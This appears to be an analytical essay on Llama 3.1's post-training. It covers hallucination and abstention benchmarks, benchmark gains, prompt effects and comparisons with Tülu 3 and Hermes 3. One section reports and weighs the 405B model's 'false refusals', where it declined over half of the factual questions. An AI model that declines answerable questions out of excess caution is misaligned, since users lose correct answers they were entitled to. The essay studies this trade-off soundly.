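### How often Llama 3.1 declines to answer

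Meta doesn't report how much the procedure reduced hallucination. Bang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, tested the finished models on 5,000 short questions written from Wikipedia pages. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses, and its verdicts on whether a model had declined and whether an answer was correct were both about 96% accurate. In another test, they asked about things that don't exist, such as species with made-up names, and counted how often each model treated them as real. The shares of all questions that got wrong answers follow from their figures:

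| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, when it answered | Treated invented things as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 48.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 37.3% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 50.2% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9% | 18.5% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 40.1% |
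| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 45.2% | 42.3% |

The 405B model had the lowest error rate of all 13 models when it answered, but it declined to answer more than half the questions. Bang and colleagues call these "false refusals" because the answers were probably in the training data. Under Meta's principle, though, the model is right to decline if it saw a fact in training but didn't retain it.

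Llama 3.3 70B is mainly Llama 3.1 70B with new post-training, so comparing the two helps show whether the older version's refusals were justified. Llama 3.3 declined 32 fewer questions in every 100, giving about 10 more correct answers and 22 more wrong ones. If both versions have about the same knowledge, Llama 3.1 would have given wrong answers to most of the extra questions that Llama 3.3 answered. Its refusals were therefore far from random, but they also held back a fair number of correct answers.

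*KGHaluBench* (2026) finds a similar benefit from caution. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of its questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined the remaining questions, about 31%, compared with 83% in *HalluLens*, so its refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of questions.

The 405B model's results on invented things are impressive, since Meta's procedure only asks about things mentioned in the pre-training data. The model must have extended its caution to unfamiliar names or learned it from other data. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because the 70B model did worse than the 8B.

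Llama 3.1 was less reliable when it wrote longer answers. Bang and colleagues also asked for answers of at least a paragraph, and the 405B model declined only 8.9% of these requests. On average, Wikipedia supported 57% of the claims in its answers, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, though unsupported claims aren't necessarily false. Meta's procedure may help less here because it teaches the model to refuse a whole question, while a good long answer should leave out doubtful details and keep the rest.

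The procedure also gives the model little practice with questions that have no good answer, because each question comes from a snippet that contains the answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on such questions, including ones with false premises or missing details. They found that knowing when not to answer remained unsolved and that making models larger helped little.

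## What the benchmark results say about the recipe

A benchmark score for Llama 3 reflects the base model, the post-training and the way the test was run. Comparing scores before and after post-training partly separates the first two. A better test is to compare models that other teams built from the same base weights.

### Scores before and after post-training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives scores for both the base and the post-trained models on several benchmarks:

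| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 37.2 → 72.6 | 58.5 → 80.5 | 61.0 → 89.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.3 → 51.9 | 41.4 → 68.0 | 53.8 → 73.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.2 → 84.5 | 83.7 → 95.1 | 89.0 → 96.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 37.1 → 48.3 | 53.8 → 66.4 | 61.6 → 73.3 |
| MMLU (mostly knowledge) | 66.7 → 69.4 | 79.3 → 83.6 | 85.2 → 87.3 |

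Post-training improves scores most in code and mathematics, where Meta could check its training data automatically, and least on MMLU. This is roughly what we'd expect if post-training adds little knowledge. On HumanEval, the post-trained 8B model beats the base 405B model by almost 12 points.

On MATH, the gain shrinks from 31.6 points to 20.0 as the models get larger, mostly because the larger models had fewer problems left to get right. The share of wrong answers fell by 40% to 45% at every size.

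HumanEval has only 164 problems, so small differences mean little. The 405B base model solved four more problems than the 70B base model, and Meta's 95% confidence interval for each score is about 7.5 percentage points either way. After post-training, the gap was 14 problems. The largest model may have gained more from post-training, or its base score may have been low by chance.

### How much of the gain comes from the test

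Meta tested the post-trained models on HumanEval and MATH without worked examples in the prompt. The paper's tables of base-model scores mostly omit the prompt settings, which Meta published separately. A base model usually needs examples to show it what an answer should look like, so the base and post-trained scores may have been measured with different kinds of prompts.

Such differences can be large. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 42.5, 56.4 and 66.6 for Meta's 8B, 70B and 405B Instruct models on its own version of MATH. Meta had reported 51.9, 68.0 and 73.8. On a DeepMind mathematics benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 20.0 with a prompt adapted from base-model testing and 39.4 with one written for chat models. The weights were identical, so changing the prompt can add as many points as post-training seems to.

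Familiarity with the type of problem also matters. Meta experimented with adding the GSM8K and MATH training problems at the end of pre-training. This improved the 8B base model by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but made almost no difference to the 405B model. Meta doesn't say whether these are percentage points. If they are, a little training on similar problems raised the 8B model's GSM8K score nearly as much as post-training did, which added 27 points. Meta left these problems out of the real pre-training run, so the familiarity may have come from the post-training data instead.

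Test questions can also leak into the training data. A leak during pre-training would affect the scores in both columns, but a leak during post-training would look like an improvement. Meta removed post-training prompts that exactly matched a benchmark question, but this check misses a problem with one number changed. Lambert and colleagues instead looked for shared runs of eight tokens, and removed the 11.3% of one public mathematics dataset that overlapped with MATH. How much a similar search would have found in Meta's data is unknown.

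### Comparisons with other models of 2024

On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6, compared with 84.3 for GPT-4, 85.6 for GPT-4o and 88.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark has about 500 instructions, so the sampling error is around three points either way. The lead over GPT-4 is probably real, but the lead over Claude could be chance. Meta gives no IFEval scores for its base models.

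A high IFEval score may also not carry over to other instructions. Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD, a test with 52 kinds of constraint that IFEval doesn't use, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0 on IFEval but 34.5 on IFEval-OOD, and their own 70B model scored 83.2 and 27.8. They suspect that developers have overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. But some of the new constraints are plainly harder, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, so overfitting may explain only part of the drop.

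Meta also ran a human evaluation with about 7,000 prompts covering English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, as well as longer conversations in the first three areas. About 60% were hard, and the teams building the models had no access to any of the prompts. Annotators compared two responses on a seven-point scale. Meta counted a win only when one response was "better" or "much better", so a slight but consistent preference would not show up in the win rates.

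Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as GPT-4 overall. It won on longer reasoning and coding conversations and lost on the three non-English languages. It matched the newer GPT-4o on English prompts. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a newer model, in English but trailed it in coding and reasoning.

These results are good evidence that Meta had built a competitive assistant by mid-2024, but weak evidence about the recipe, because the rivals differ from Llama in many ways besides post-training, including the base model. Meta also found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced the annotators. Post-training shapes all three, but annotators may prefer a tidier answer even when the model that wrote it isn't more capable. Comparing Llama's own SFT and DPO checkpoints would have been more informative about the recipe.

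### Other recipes on the same base weights

Because Meta released the base models, other teams could post-train them differently. The most thorough attempt is Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also published its data and code. Ai2 ran three stages once each:

1. SFT used about 939,000 prompts, with responses from people, GPT-4o and other models.
2. DPO used 271,000 pairs for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B. GPT-4o rated the responses, some of which came from Ai2's own SFT model.
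3. Reinforcement learning used PPO with verifiable rewards. The smaller models trained on about 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts, and the 405B model on MATH's training problems alone.

Nous Research also started from the three Llama 3.1 base models. Its *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a shorter recipe, with four passes over the data in SFT and then DPO.

Lambert and colleagues tested all these models in one framework. The table gives average scores:

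| Model | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 62.9 | 74.1 | 79.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 60.6 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 65.1 | 76.2 | 80.7 |
| Hermes 3 | – | 68.5 | 73.5 |

The 405B column uses fewer benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the others.

Tülu 3 outscored Meta's model at every size, but most of its lead comes from AlpacaEval 2 and a set of safety tests. On the remaining benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and IFEval, the two recipes are practically tied. Tülu 3 averages 66.1 to Llama's 65.6 at 8B, 77.7 to 78.0 at 70B, and 83.6 to 83.1 at 405B.

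AlpacaEval 2 scores deserve some suspicion here, because a GPT-4 model judges the responses and Ai2 used GPT-4o to write and rate much of its data. Scores on this benchmark can also rise while others fall. When Nvidia made Nemotron 70B by further training Meta's finished 70B Instruct model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 33.4 to 66.1, while IFEval fell from 88.0 to 79.9, GSM8K from 93.7 to 84.7 and the overall average from 74.1 to 72.0.

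Ai2 had also chosen its data and settings by watching these benchmarks. To check for overfitting, it kept seven others aside until the end, and on those Meta's models were ahead:

| Average of seven held-out benchmarks | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 36.4 | 51.3 |
| Tülu 3 | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 30.7 | 43.1 |

This comparison has its own biases, mostly in Meta's favour. Meta had already reported results on several of the seven benchmarks, so those were new only to Ai2. On another benchmark, a Llama model judged most of the responses by comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Tülu 3 also lost points on the DeepMind mathematics test because it wrote answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, but Llama 3.1 70B stays about 2.7 points ahead even without that test. I wouldn't trust either average to rank the two recipes, which look close enough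 that the choice of benchmarks decides the winner.

Hermes 3 is further behind. Its recipe looks like a simplified version of Meta's, with the same two training methods, but at 70B it scored 41.9 on MATH against Llama's 56.4. Its average is low partly because it refuses fewer unsafe requests, and some scores are low because its answers were in the wrong format. Without safety, the gap at 70B is still 4.5 points. Evidently, we can't predict much about how good a model will be from knowing that its team used SFT and DPO.

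The base model can matter more than either recipe. When Ai2 fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on its SFT data, Qwen scored 49.4 on MATH and Llama scored 31.5.

### What else differs between Llama and Tülu 3

It would be easy to read Tülu 3 as proof that six rounds, human annotators and rejection sampling were unnecessary. Ai2 considered rejection sampling and left it out of the final recipe. But the two teams were not solving the same problem:

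| | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Tülu 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Six | One |
| Preference labels | Human annotators | GPT-4o |
| Source of SFT responses | Mostly Llama 3 models | Public datasets, GPT-4o and other models |
| DPO learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Last stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Longest SFT examples | About 128,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Tool use among the target skills | Yes | No |

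The source of the responses is probably the most important difference. Ai2 could use responses from finished models as good as the one it was trying to build, and its pool of models for preference data included Llama 3.1. Meta had to raise its largest model to that level mainly with the model's own outputs, which was the purpose of the rounds. Meta's model also had to handle tools, long documents and eight languages, and Ai2's averages don't measure the first two.

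Chance also affects the scores. Ai2 trained its 70B SFT model three times, changing only the random seed, and the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. That 2.6-point spread is larger than the final 2.1-point gap between Tülu 3 70B and Llama. The 8B scores varied much less, ranging from 59.8 to 60.1 across five seeds.

Each stage of Tülu 3 starts from the previous stage's model, so the effect of each is easier to see. DPO raised the 70B average by 3.6 points, with large gains on AlpacaEval 2 (26.3 to 49.6) and MATH (53.7 to 62.3). Reinforcement learning then added almost nothing to the 70B average. It helped more at 405B, where DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9 and only 75 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 67.3.

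The details of DPO also affected the scores. In an early Ai2 test on one public dataset, plain DPO with a β of 0.1, the value Meta used, scored 55.2, slightly below the SFT model's 55.7. A version that divides each log-probability by the length of the response scored 57.3. Ai2 tried only one setting of plain DPO, without Meta's likelihood term, so the test doesn't show how well Meta's version works. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took about 14 times as much machine time.

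Changes to the data had larger effects on individual skills. Removing the mathematics data from the 8B SFT mix lowered the GSM8K score from 76.2 to 64.1, and removing the synthetic data written for specific skills lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. For DPO, more prompts helped, but expanding a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing its prompts did not. This gives some support to Meta's practice of collecting new prompts in every round.

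Averaging SFT models made no real difference in Ai2's Tülu 3 project. The best average scored 60.2 at 8B and 72.5 at 70B, while the best single runs scored 60.1 and 72.6. Ai2's models differed only in their seeds, whereas Meta's also differed in data and settings, which should make averaging more useful. Lambert had earlier written in Interconnects that averaging and small changes to the loss bring marginal gains compared with the data. The Tülu 3 results fit that view, though he also led that project.

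### The ablations that are missing

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. To credit a particular part of Meta's recipe, we would need comparisons like these:

| Component | Comparison needed | What Meta reports for the text models |
|---|---|---|
| Six rounds | Scores after each round | Nothing |
| Rejection sampling | SFT on the best of K responses or on a random one | No gain for tool use, nothing for other skills |
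| DPO | The same model before and after DPO | Nothing |
| DPO instead of PPO | Both methods with equal data or equal compute | DPO did better, without scores |
| Changes to the DPO loss | DPO without masking or without the likelihood term | The faults they addressed, without scores |
| Averaging | The averaged model and its best member | Nothing |
| Human preferences | The same pairs with labels from a model | Nothing |
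| Data for one skill | The same mix without that data | Conclusions for several skills, mostly without scores |

Meta clearly ran more experiments than it published, including those it used to choose its share of long documents and its filter for coding data. For safety, it does plot the results of different data mixes for the 8B and 70B models, but the plot supports a claim about the balance of safety data, not about any of the training methods.

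A proper ablation of this loop would also be expensive. If Meta had dropped DPO from the first round, different models would have written the second round's responses, and annotators would have had to compare those instead. Every later round would also have needed new human data. Ai2's recipe is much easier to ablate, since its final 70B training runs took only about 7,300 GPU hours in total and needed no new annotation between stages.

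Meta could have tested DPO and rejection sampling by leaving out one at a time in the sixth round only, using the data it already had. This would have shown what each added to a model that had already benefited from five rounds of both. The results would probably understate their value over the whole process, but each test would have required one extra training run and no new annotators.
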